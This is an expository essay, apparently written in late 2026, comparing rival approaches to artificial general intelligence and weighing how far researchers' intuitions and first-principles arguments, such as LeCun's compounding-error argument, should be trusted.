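# Intuition and evidence in the choice between rival approaches to artificial general intelligence

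## The rival approaches to general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. "General" distinguishes it from programs built for a single job, such as a chess engine that beats every human player but can do nothing else. The founders of AI research wanted to build general intelligence. When that proved too hard, most of the field turned to special-purpose systems during the 1970s and 1980s. A small group of researchers revived the original aim under the new name in the early 2000s. Pei Wang, one of those researchers, gives this history in the online guide *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated in February 2026).

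These researchers never settled on a method. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum counted 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank (*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, 2020). They called the figure a lower bound because they searched mainly in English and only in public sources. The four largest projects that year were OpenAI, DeepMind and two academic brain projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Size alone could not have shown that OpenAI and DeepMind would soon dominate the field.

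Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, wrote in a 2018 essay that the field's pioneers proceed largely by "experiment and intuition". They have no theory of general intelligence that would let them predict whether a thinking machine will work, as an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand before building it. Goertzel presented his own preferred approach as an intuition too, meaning a judgement that a person holds with confidence but without being able to fully state the reasons. It is hard to know how much weight such confidence deserves when equally experienced people feel it about incompatible plans.

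### What counts as AGI

The rival approaches disagree partly about the goal. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI by whether the machine must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure with the kinds of tests psychologists use on people. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew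 beforehand and how much practice it had, and puts little weight on how much it can already do.

Whether today's systems count as AGI depends on the definition chosen. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that these systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, the claim passed under the one based on task performance and failed under three others. It could not be settled under the economic family for lack of data on whether the systems replace workers. One person did all the scoring, and the systems have improved a good deal since, so these verdicts may no longer hold.

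The split has outlived them, though. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a threshold. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years earlier, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could take on an open-ended range of requests. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact and would need to read far less than a person does, a standard the machines of 2026 are far from meeting.

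Definitions of AGI also tend to go with particular methods. Wang observes that the best way to reach one of these goals is usually a poor way to reach the others. Goldfeder and colleagues reject every existing definition, propose a new one based on speed of adaptation, and conclude that it favours world models, the approach of their co-author Yann LeCun. This need not be dishonest, since a person convinced that intelligence is mostly fast learning will naturally define it and try to build it that way. But it means that a definition of AGI often contains the intuition in dispute, and so cannot be a neutral test of the rival approaches.

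### The main approaches

An approach is a family of methods together with the claim that developing them will lead to AGI. Seven approaches have serious backing, and the first has produced ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Those systems are large language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Larger models have hundreds of billions of them. Training text is first cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the text reads "the capital of France is" and the network assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the training program scores the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.6. A probability of 0.9 would give an error of about 0.1. Gradient descent then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction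 that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats over an enormous body of text. The network learns grammar and geography without anyone programming them in, because both improve its predictions.

Two further stages turn this predictor into a useful product. In the first, human raters, and increasingly other AI systems, judge its answers, and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error from rewards. It attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing software, often ones whose results a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The developers then freeze the parameters, as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains, so the finished model does not keep learning as a person would. Supporters of this approach believe that scaling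 (more parameters, data and computation) combined with reinforcement learning will be enough to reach AGI. Dario Amodei, a leading supporter, left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with colleagues who went on to found Anthropic, and has said that the group already had strong convictions about scaling, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*.

Richard Sutton and David Silver want AI systems to get most of their knowledge by trial and error, acting and seeing what happens. In language models, by contrast, trial and error refines a network that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, holds that "intelligence is created and maintained from run-time experience", as quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. In City AM's *Former Deepmind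 star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, Silver, formerly of DeepMind, compares human data to a fossil fuel, a wonderful shortcut that will not last. He plans to train agents in simulated environments, where they can develop abilities without human examples. Sutton emphasizes agents that keep learning while they work.

LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for twelve years, is betting on world models, internal models that predict how a situation will change, especially after an action. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun thinks language models are useful but will not reach real intelligence. He favours a design called the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which compresses what it observes into an abstract summary, discards detail that does not matter, and predicts the next summary instead of every pixel. An agent with such a model could predict the results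 of an action before taking it. In an early demonstration, a robot running V-JEPA 2, a version Meta built, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. So far, such planning works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

Chollet and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think that neural networks need help from explicit symbols. Chollet prefers program search, in which a system sees a few examples of a problem with their solutions and looks for a short computer program that reproduces all of the solutions. Shown three coloured grids before and after some change, it might find the program "mirror the shape, then recolour it" and apply that to a fourth grid. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, so a neural network can suggest which ones to try first. Systems that combine neural networks with symbols, rules or programs are called neurosymbolic.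 Marcus has long argued for such hybrids and regards ordinary deep networks as little more than huge lookup tables. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel on Viable Paths to True AGI*, Goertzel thinks this picture is partly true but misses how subtly the networks store and weigh patterns.

Goertzel's work belongs to the older tradition of cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a plan for a whole mind, with parts for memory, perception, reasoning, learning and choice of action, and its builders claim that intelligence comes from these parts working together. Soar and ACT-R are long-running academic examples. Goertzel's OpenCog project adopted a detailed design covering all aspects of intelligence, on the hypothesis that the complete system would reach the human level when run on a reasonably large network of computers. Wang's system NARS instead starts from a single logic made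 for a reasoner that never has enough knowledge or time. Wang extends that logic in stages, hoping that the same machinery will also produce learning and planning.

In principle, brain emulation needs no theory of intelligence. The brain produces intelligence, so a sufficiently faithful software copy should produce it too. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who launched both Lausanne projects, is the best-known advocate of large-scale brain simulation. It is hard to know how faithful the copy must be. According to Wang, the standing challenge for anyone who starts from brain structure is that some biological details may be impossible to copy and some may be irrelevant.

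At the other extreme, Marcus Hutter starts from mathematics. With Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ that pays out bounded rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. An agent scores well by achieving goals in many environments, and simple environments count for more. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation it requires is uncomputable. Hutter has described a version with limits on time and program length, but its value so far lies more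 in saying what perfect general intelligence would be than in showing how to build any.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The strongest AI systems all come from the first approach. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, did well even on a test from a rival tradition. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is the interactive successor to Chollet's puzzles. It places an agent in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, and the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% when ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, connected it in the standard way, and 99.9% through a connection that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human in the comparison group. The AGI Society notes that in the same weeks OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about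 the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. None of the other six approaches has produced a system of comparable breadth.

Several leading researchers remain unconvinced. Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose early work did much to start the enthusiasm for scale, thinks the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds it faster than a person but lacking a creative spark. Even Hassabis, who now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, said in April 2026 that continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning were unsolved, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says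 human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

Transformer calls the doubt about scaling "just a hunch", since there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. That seems fair, but one could have said roughly the same of Amodei's conviction in 2020, when most of the results that now support it did not exist. His hunch now has the stronger support, after six years of successes. But those successes show that scaling has worked so far, and the dispute is over whether it will supply what is still missing.

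### Decisive evidence and why there is none

Evidence would be decisive if supporters of all the rival approaches accepted that it settled which one is right. For example, if a model trained in the ordinary way, with only scale added, could learn an unfamiliar trade on the job as quickly as an apprentice and remember it the next month, Sutton and LeCun would have very few objections left. A proof that no such model could ever do this would be just as damaging to the case for scaling.

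"There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", the AGI Society writes, and ARC Prize warns against treating a perfect score on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark as proof of AGI. Results that fall short of AGI are even harder to interpret. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, concluded that human-level AGI may be fairly easy to recognise once it exists, for instance by sending a robot through university, but that measures of partial progress remain controversial. The field lacks a theory of intelligence that could be used to work out how much progress towards AGI a given score represents.

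Poor results can hardly refute the less developed approaches. OpenCog's hypothesis is about the complete design on adequate hardware, so a weak result from an incomplete version does not disprove it. A supporter of brain emulation can always answer a failure by asking for a more detailed emulation. Such answers may be legitimate, since neural networks also looked weak for decades until computers became powerful enough. But they leave an outsider with no way to tell a good idea that lacks resources from a bad one.

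Success is ambiguous too, because the working systems mix methods. Sutton denies that purely generative AI can make discoveries, but he counts AlphaProof, a mathematics system, and Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model, among the systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery", because they can check their output against a proof or a test. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* sets out the argument. Amodei would therefore count a breakthrough by Claude Code as evidence for scaling, while Sutton would count it as evidence for learning from feedback. The approaches also do not strictly exclude one another. If language models reached AGI next year, that would refute everyone who had called them a dead end, but world models or program search might have got there as well, perhaps with far less data.

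In the days of GPT-3, Goertzel and Bach spent about an hour and a half on a beach near Seattle debating whether bigger versions of existing deep networks could become AGI. Goertzel was fairly sure that they could not, unless researchers also added other architectures and ideas. Bach was less sure. Both had worked on the problem for decades and had the same systems to look at.

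## What research intuition is and when it deserves trust

An intuition of the kind Goertzel described combines confidence with reasons that the person cannot fully state, but people often use the word more loosely, to include guesses and unstated arguments. Someone who is guessing lacks the confidence, and if made to bet on one of the seven approaches, may name one without feeling anything about it either way. An unstated argument rests on reasons that the person can give when asked. When Silver explains that human data will run out, other people can check the argument, and his confidence no longer matters much.

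A wish is harder to tell from an intuition because the two can feel exactly the same. Someone who has spent twenty years on a cognitive architecture badly wants it to work, and that makes favourable evidence easier to remember. A rough check is to ask whether they would still be confident if a rival laboratory were going to get the credit. Research taste is the skill of choosing good problems, designing good experiments and reading their results correctly. A researcher with taste will have many sound intuitions, but one strong intuition is no sign of taste, since people without the skill have strong intuitions too.

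### Where good and bad intuitions come from

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, is probably the most useful account of when to trust an expert's intuition. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who decide well under pressure, such as fire company commanders, while Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which intuitive judgement commonly went wrong. The two psychologists expected to disagree, but they report that they ended up agreeing on most of what mattered.

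Both accept Herbert Simon's definition: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." Simon's work with William Chase led to an estimate that chess masters store 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which let them see a good move without calculating every alternative. Fire commanders usually consider a single plan, imagine carrying it out, and adopt it if nothing goes wrong. Nurses in intensive care for newborns could spot infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Interviewers who took them through particular cases found the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. So an inability to give reasons does not count against an intuition, since the nurses were responding to signs that really did predict infection before they could say what those signs were.

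Bad intuitions also come from memory. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, yet he still felt the same insight in each new interview. People often make such errors because they answer an easier question than the one they were asked. When they hear that a student read fluently at age four and have to guess her university grades, most pick a grade about as impressive as the early reading, although the two are only weakly related. Someone asked whether an approach to AI will reach AGI could easily make a similar mistake and judge how impressive its latest demonstration was, which is a much easier question.

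People cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it is the nurse's kind or the interviewer's. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent a person's information is, whatever its quality. They therefore recommend judging an expert's intuition by how the expert could have learned, not by how sure the expert feels. Confidence based on consistency is a particular danger in AGI research, where a theory of the whole mind can be consistent before anyone has built a system based on it.

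Intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict the outcome, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Poker is regular enough because good bets win more often over time, even though any one of them may lose. The price of a single stock is not, since it would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Long-term political forecasting also fails the test. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

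### The choice of an AGI approach under the two conditions

It is unclear whether the first condition holds. Neural networks behave fairly regularly during training, and somebody who has trained many of them can predict a good deal about the next one. But choosing an approach means betting on which method will reach AGI, and nobody has ever observed that outcome. There may be early signs of the right approach, as there are of infection in newborns, but nobody can currently know what they are. The winner will also depend on money, chips, regulation and where talented people decide to work, and these look more like the political events Tetlock studied than like chess.

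The field may also be what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a wicked environment, in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. The standard example is an early 20th-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself. Confidence in an AI approach can also be self-fulfilling. Investors who believe in scaling pay for larger computers, the larger computers produce better language models, and the better models confirm the belief. Cognitive architectures received far less money, so their poor results are weaker evidence against them than they seem. The success of language models is still real, because a bad method would have wasted the investment, but researchers have very little idea what the other approaches would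 have achieved with similar funding.

The choice of an approach clearly fails the second condition. A chess player finishes thousands of games, but an approach can take decades to prove itself, so a researcher may see only one or two outcomes in a career. Suppose one judge picks the better of two options 60% of the time and another tosses a coin. Telling them apart by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of crediting the coin-tosser with skill and an 80% chance of detecting real skill) takes about 150 judgements, or 3,000 years at twenty years per judgement.

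The feedback is ambiguous even when it arrives. Amodei and Sutton, for example, can each claim Claude Code as a success. A researcher who draws the wrong lesson from such a result may never find out.

### Conviction that survives contrary experiments

Some of the most successful people in the field rely on strong convictions anyway. Sutskever explained why he does in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He looks for ideas that combine "beauty, simplicity, elegance, correct inspiration from the brain", and he thinks that the more of these an idea has, the more confident a researcher can be in what he calls a top-down belief. Such a belief keeps the researcher going when experiments contradict it. An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug, and the data alone may not show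 which, so someone who always trusted the data would give up on some correct ideas.

Geoffrey Hinton, with whom Sutskever studied, worked on neural networks through the decades when most of the field had given up on them. Hinton reasoned similarly that since brains learn by changing the strengths of connections between neurons, some artificial version of that process ought to work.

The argument about bugs is sound, but it has a limit. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure of an idea. If the idea is right, an experiment still fails 30% of the time because of bugs, and if it is wrong, the experiment fails 95% of the time. After one failure the researcher should be about 74% sure, after two about 47%, and after three about 22%, provided each experiment was a fresh attempt without the same bug. The numbers are invented, but with any plausible ones the researcher should stay confident through a few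 failures and then start to doubt the idea. Sutskever's account explains why researchers need some stubbornness, but not when they should stop.

The objection about coherence also applies to Sutskever's criteria. Beauty and simplicity are close to what makes information coherent, so they may produce confidence in false ideas as readily as in true ones. Inspiration from the brain is a better guide, because the brain is an actual example of general intelligence. But Hinton and Markram both took inspiration from it and ended up with very different programmes. Sutskever requires the inspiration to be "correct", which is hard to judge because it takes another intuition to say which features of the brain matter.

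Kahneman and Klein recommend a quick check on this kind of commitment, which Klein calls a premortem. Team members imagine that their plan has failed badly, and each takes two minutes to write down why. Treating the failure as a fact makes it easier to criticise the plan and brings out doubts that a committed group tends to suppress. A team might learn from this which bad results its members would privately regard as serious, but not whether its approach is right.

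### Why some people will look far-sighted

An obvious argument for trusting Hinton's and Sutskever's intuition is that they were right. Sutskever co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the boom in deep learning, and later backed scaling at OpenAI.

Having backed the approach that succeeds is weaker evidence of good intuition than it seems. Suppose 100 researchers each pick one of ten approaches at random, and one of the ten later produces AGI. About ten researchers will have backed it years in advance, while ninety colleagues told them they were wrong, and some will have carried on through a string of failed experiments. When interviewers ask how they knew, they will give honest answers, perhaps about elegance or the brain, but the true explanation will be luck. The other ninety may have been just as stubborn and just as sure, but few people will ask them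 about it. Kahneman and Klein warn that lucky people of this sort are prone to an illusion of skill, and they point to finance as a rich source of examples.

Real researchers do not choose at random, and some presumably choose better than others. Suppose that ten of the hundred are skilled and pick the winning approach 30% of the time, while the other ninety pick it 10% of the time. After one round, about twelve researchers will have chosen correctly, of whom three are skilled and nine are lucky. If everybody chooses again among ten new approaches, about one skilled researcher and one lucky one will have been right both times. A single success therefore raises the chance that a researcher is skilled from 10% to 25%, and a second raises it to 50%. These successes are evidence of skill, but much weaker evidence than a reputation for vision suggests.

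The second figure assumes that the two choices were independent, but Sutskever's were not. AlexNet and scaling both succeeded largely because neural networks improve with more data and computation, so they are closer to one and a half successes than to two. His current belief in a return to research is a new bet. Investors have already backed it by putting $3 billion into his company, Safe Superintelligence, about which little else is known, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Amodei worked at OpenAI for many of the same years and came away with a different intuition about scaling.

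### Measurements of research judgement

Choices between whole approaches are too rare to study statistically, but smaller research judgements are common enough. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked whether experts can tell which of two ideas will work better before anyone runs the experiment. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and removed the results. They counted the idea that had won on more of the paper's benchmarks as the better one. They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and assigned five to each of five topics. Two thirds had published on their topic. Each judgement took nine minutes on average.

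The majority vote of the five experts was right on 48.9% of the 45 pairs, about what coin-tossing would give. Wen and colleagues then used the same pairs to pick out the best expert on each topic, and even these experts were right only 60.0% of the time. The experts did not agree with each other much either. An individual expert sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% if all five had tossed coins.

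With only 45 pairs, a score of 48.9% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so the experts may have had modest skill that the test missed. Wen and colleagues also describe the pairs as a challenging subset, and researchers don't choose projects by spending nine minutes with a summary. Still, the experts were judging ideas in their own specialty and may well have expected to do better.

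A language model did better. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and their outcomes, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It scored 64.4% on the experts' pairs and 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Without that training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did no better than chance, even with the same search tool.

This contrast fits the two conditions closely. The trained model's success shows that the descriptions contained cues to the outcome, so the environment was regular enough. The untrained model and the experts had read many papers, but neither had practised on thousands of pairs with an immediate answer after each. Human researchers hardly ever get such practice. They mostly read about ideas that worked, because those are the ones people publish, and they learn of their own failures slowly and a few at a time.

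People do better when they can run experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, eight open-ended problems such as choosing the training data for a small language model. The experts described each experiment to an AI coding agent, which wrote the code, ran it and reported back. They could use at most 40 hours of computation on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models the same agent and computation limit, then compared how much computation each model and the best expert on each problem needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to reach the score the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

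OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, meaning that the expert would have needed only about 7% of o1's computation to match its result. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 2026 models, reached 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest expert first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

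Much of this skill seems to depend on good feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few for the drop to be statistically reliable. The experts did not attempt this harder version, so nobody knows how far their performance would have fallen. Jaffe and Sherburn did not try to measure how well the models or experts choose problems worth solving, which is the part of taste closest to choosing an approach.

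Many research questions have no score, and the only available standard is what other experts think. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals written by a language model. One researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of others who had rated them separately 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement did not improve overall after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their ratings (49%), but it was 68% among post-discussion judgements that they marked as strongly confident.

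That last figure is mild evidence for relying on confidence, which Kahneman and Klein distrust. But it comes from only 65 comparisons, and it measures agreement, which researchers would also show if they shared the same mistaken views. For the benchmark itself, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had seen a large difference in quality. They estimate that experienced researchers agree on these pairs 77% of the time, and the best model they tested matched the preferred answer 60% of the time. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal for their first ratings, and a reader commented on *TASTE* that neither people nor models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

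Agreement is an especially poor standard for bold ideas. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores language models by how closely their proposals match what a research community went on to publish. Hinton would have scored badly on that measure for most of his career. Still, unpopular ideas are usually unpopular for a reason, and people remember the few exceptions. When experts reviewed the *IdeaTaste* proposals without knowing who had written them, they rated the ones that matched no published work lowest.

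### From small comparisons to whole approaches

There is a reasonable case that skill in small judgements makes someone a better judge of a whole approach. Working on an approach for ten years means making thousands of small decisions, such as whether a bad result is a bug, whether an improvement will last in a larger model, and which obstacle to attack next. A researcher who gets these right will take the approach further than others could, and should also notice sooner when it has stopped working. The result from Wen and colleagues adds a little support. Their system learned from older ideas and then predicted how newer ones would turn out, getting 63.6% of 33 unpublished comparisons right. So at least some of what makes an idea work carries over to ideas that nobody has tried.

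The case against trusting research intuition rests on what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, or being expert in some parts of a job but not others. They think this is normal among professionals. Financial analysts may be good at judging whether a company will do well, yet have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Experts often don't know where their skill ends, and success at short-term tasks makes them overconfident about long-term ones.

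The tests give no reason to expect the skill to extend that far. Wen and colleagues paired only methods from the same paper, which had the same goal and benchmarks. The problems that Jaffe and Sherburn describe involve training and adjusting neural networks. Someone could score perfectly on both tests without having any idea whether neural networks need to be supplemented with explicit symbols. The tests also didn't reward much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in the models' 540 solutions or in the human experts' submissions. Most combined known techniques, and a new approach to AGI presumably needs more than that.

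Nobody has followed researchers for long enough to see whether the ones who do well on small comparisons also back better approaches. Until someone does, the case against trusting intuition looks stronger on the question of which approach will win. The case in favour still supports a narrower but useful trust in researchers' judgement about the near future of the methods they work with every day. A person who has trained language models for ten years has seen dozens of predictions about the next model come true or fail within months. That person has learned much less about whether language models or world models will reach AGI first, and even less about methods they have never used, although researchers often dismiss such methods with the most confidence.

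## Arguments from first principles for and against an approach

Researchers who want to win over colleagues or investors usually try to turn their intuitions into arguments. The best-known arguments about AGI start from a few simple facts about brains, probability or data and conclude that some approach must work or must fail. These arguments are short and memorable. Each has at least one premise that a reasonable opponent can deny, although in a talk it can sound like a proof.

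### The brain as an existence proof

Hinton's reason for persisting with neural networks can be stated as an argument. The brain is a physical system that learns largely by changing the strengths of the connections between its cells. People are generally intelligent. So a network of simple units that learns the same way can be generally intelligent too.

The argument does show that a physical system can have general intelligence and can learn a skill with little practice. In a September 2026 keynote to computer vision researchers, published in Chinese as Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, LeCun noted that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while billions of hours of recorded driving have not yet produced a car that can drive itself everywhere. However, the teenager also brings 17 years of other experience.

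In the same talk, LeCun said that people are not generally intelligent, because they can solve only a tiny fraction of mathematically definable problems. This barely weakens the argument, since AGI in the usual sense only has to match the range of things people can do.

The argument's weakness is its unstated premise that artificial networks share whatever features of the brain make it intelligent. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had the same existence proof in the late 1950s, when he designed the perceptron, an early network that learned by adjusting its connections. The New York Times expected it to lead to machines that could walk, talk and be conscious. By 1971, as Transformer recounts, most of the field preferred hand-written rules. The existence proof was equally strong when neural networks were out of favor and when they revived, because brains had not changed. It gave Hinton grounds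 to hope for eventual success, but it did not show which network to build.

Supporters of other approaches point to other features of the brain. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal difference learning, in which a system learns from the gap between one prediction of reward and the next. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system works in much the same way, which encourages people who favour reinforcement learning. LeCun's supporters can reply that the brain also seems to have a world model. Marcus could add that people follow explicit rules, and a builder of cognitive architectures could add that the brain has specialised parts. Some of the brain's knowledge may be innate, since babies only minutes old prefer patterns that look like faces.

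A brain has all of these features at once, and nobody can remove them one at a time to see which ones intelligence needs. Engineers can do something like that with artificial systems. Language models leave out nearly all the known biology of neurons, yet they are competent at a very wide range of tasks. Their competence is better evidence about what intelligence can do without than anything in the original argument.

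### Compounding errors

LeCun's most famous argument against language models concerns their mistakes. Suppose that each step, such as writing one token, goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and that a single error ruins the result. The probability that a run of n steps succeeds is then

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step (e = 0.01), a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time and a run of 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time. The chance of success halves about every 69 steps. If e is 0.001, it halves about every 690 steps, but the decline is still exponential, so a long enough run almost always fails. LeCun concludes that models of this kind are "doomed".

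The algebra in the argument that errors compound exponentially in autoregressive models is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the three assumptions the argument needs: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error.

The first is doubtful because many tokens hardly matter. If a model writes "large" where "big" would have been better, the answer is still right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that only 5% to 10% of tokens are decisive. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each carry the 1% risk of error and the others carry none, the answer is right 40% of the time instead of 0.004%. Arbuzov and colleagues took no measurements of their own, so this calculation is better evidence of how sensitive the formula is than of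 how models behave.

If errors are not independent, the result can be better or worse. It is better if errors cluster in the same runs. Suppose that half of all runs have no errors, because the model understands the problem, and the other half have an error rate of 2% per step. The average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of runs now get through 100 steps without an error, and 50% get through 1,000.

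Errors build up faster if one mistake makes the next more likely. Developers train a language model on text written by people, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured this in older models and found that total error grew with roughly the square of the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar effect in newer models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. The effect shrank when the experimenters deleted the earlier history. Models that do write out their reasoning seem less prone to it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one such model, Qwen3, stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn.

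The third assumption matters most. If a model that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of recovering at each later step, it will be on track about 91% of the time, however long it runs (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01)). In a less generous case, the model immediately repairs 99 out of 100 errors, but the remaining one is fatal. The table compares these two cases with the original formula and the example of clustered errors.

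| Assumption about errors | Success at 100 steps | Success at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% per step, independent and permanent | 37% | 0.004% |
| None in half the runs, 2% per step in the rest | 57% | 50% |
| 1% per step, with a 10% chance of repair at each later step | 91% | 91% |
| 1% per step, of which 99 in 100 are repairable | 99% | 90% |

In the last case the decline is still exponential, and at 10,000 steps the success rate is back down to 37%. So LeCun's formula still holds if e stands for the rate of errors that the model fails to repair. But developers can measure and reduce that rate, and the formula alone gives no reason to think they will get stuck at any particular value.

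*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun granted that the independence of errors was a strong assumption, and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might correct itself. Correction is not automatic, though, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that asking a model to reconsider can also spoil correct answers. Correction works better when something outside the model, such as a program that runs code or checks a proof, reports the error.

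### Long tasks in 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, has the most useful data on long runs. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's early results roughly fit LeCun's formula, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Under that formula, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of its two-hour ones. Ord thought the fit suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

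Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports an analysis by Gus Hamilton that allowed the risk of failure to change during a task. In the best fit for every model, the risk fell as the task went on, and it fell faster for people.

That conclusion may be wrong as well. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's cannot show whether the risk of failure falls within a task. If the risk per minute is constant within every task but higher in some tasks than in others, the successes on long tasks come mostly from the lower-risk tasks. The overall curve then looks the same as it would if risk fell within each task.

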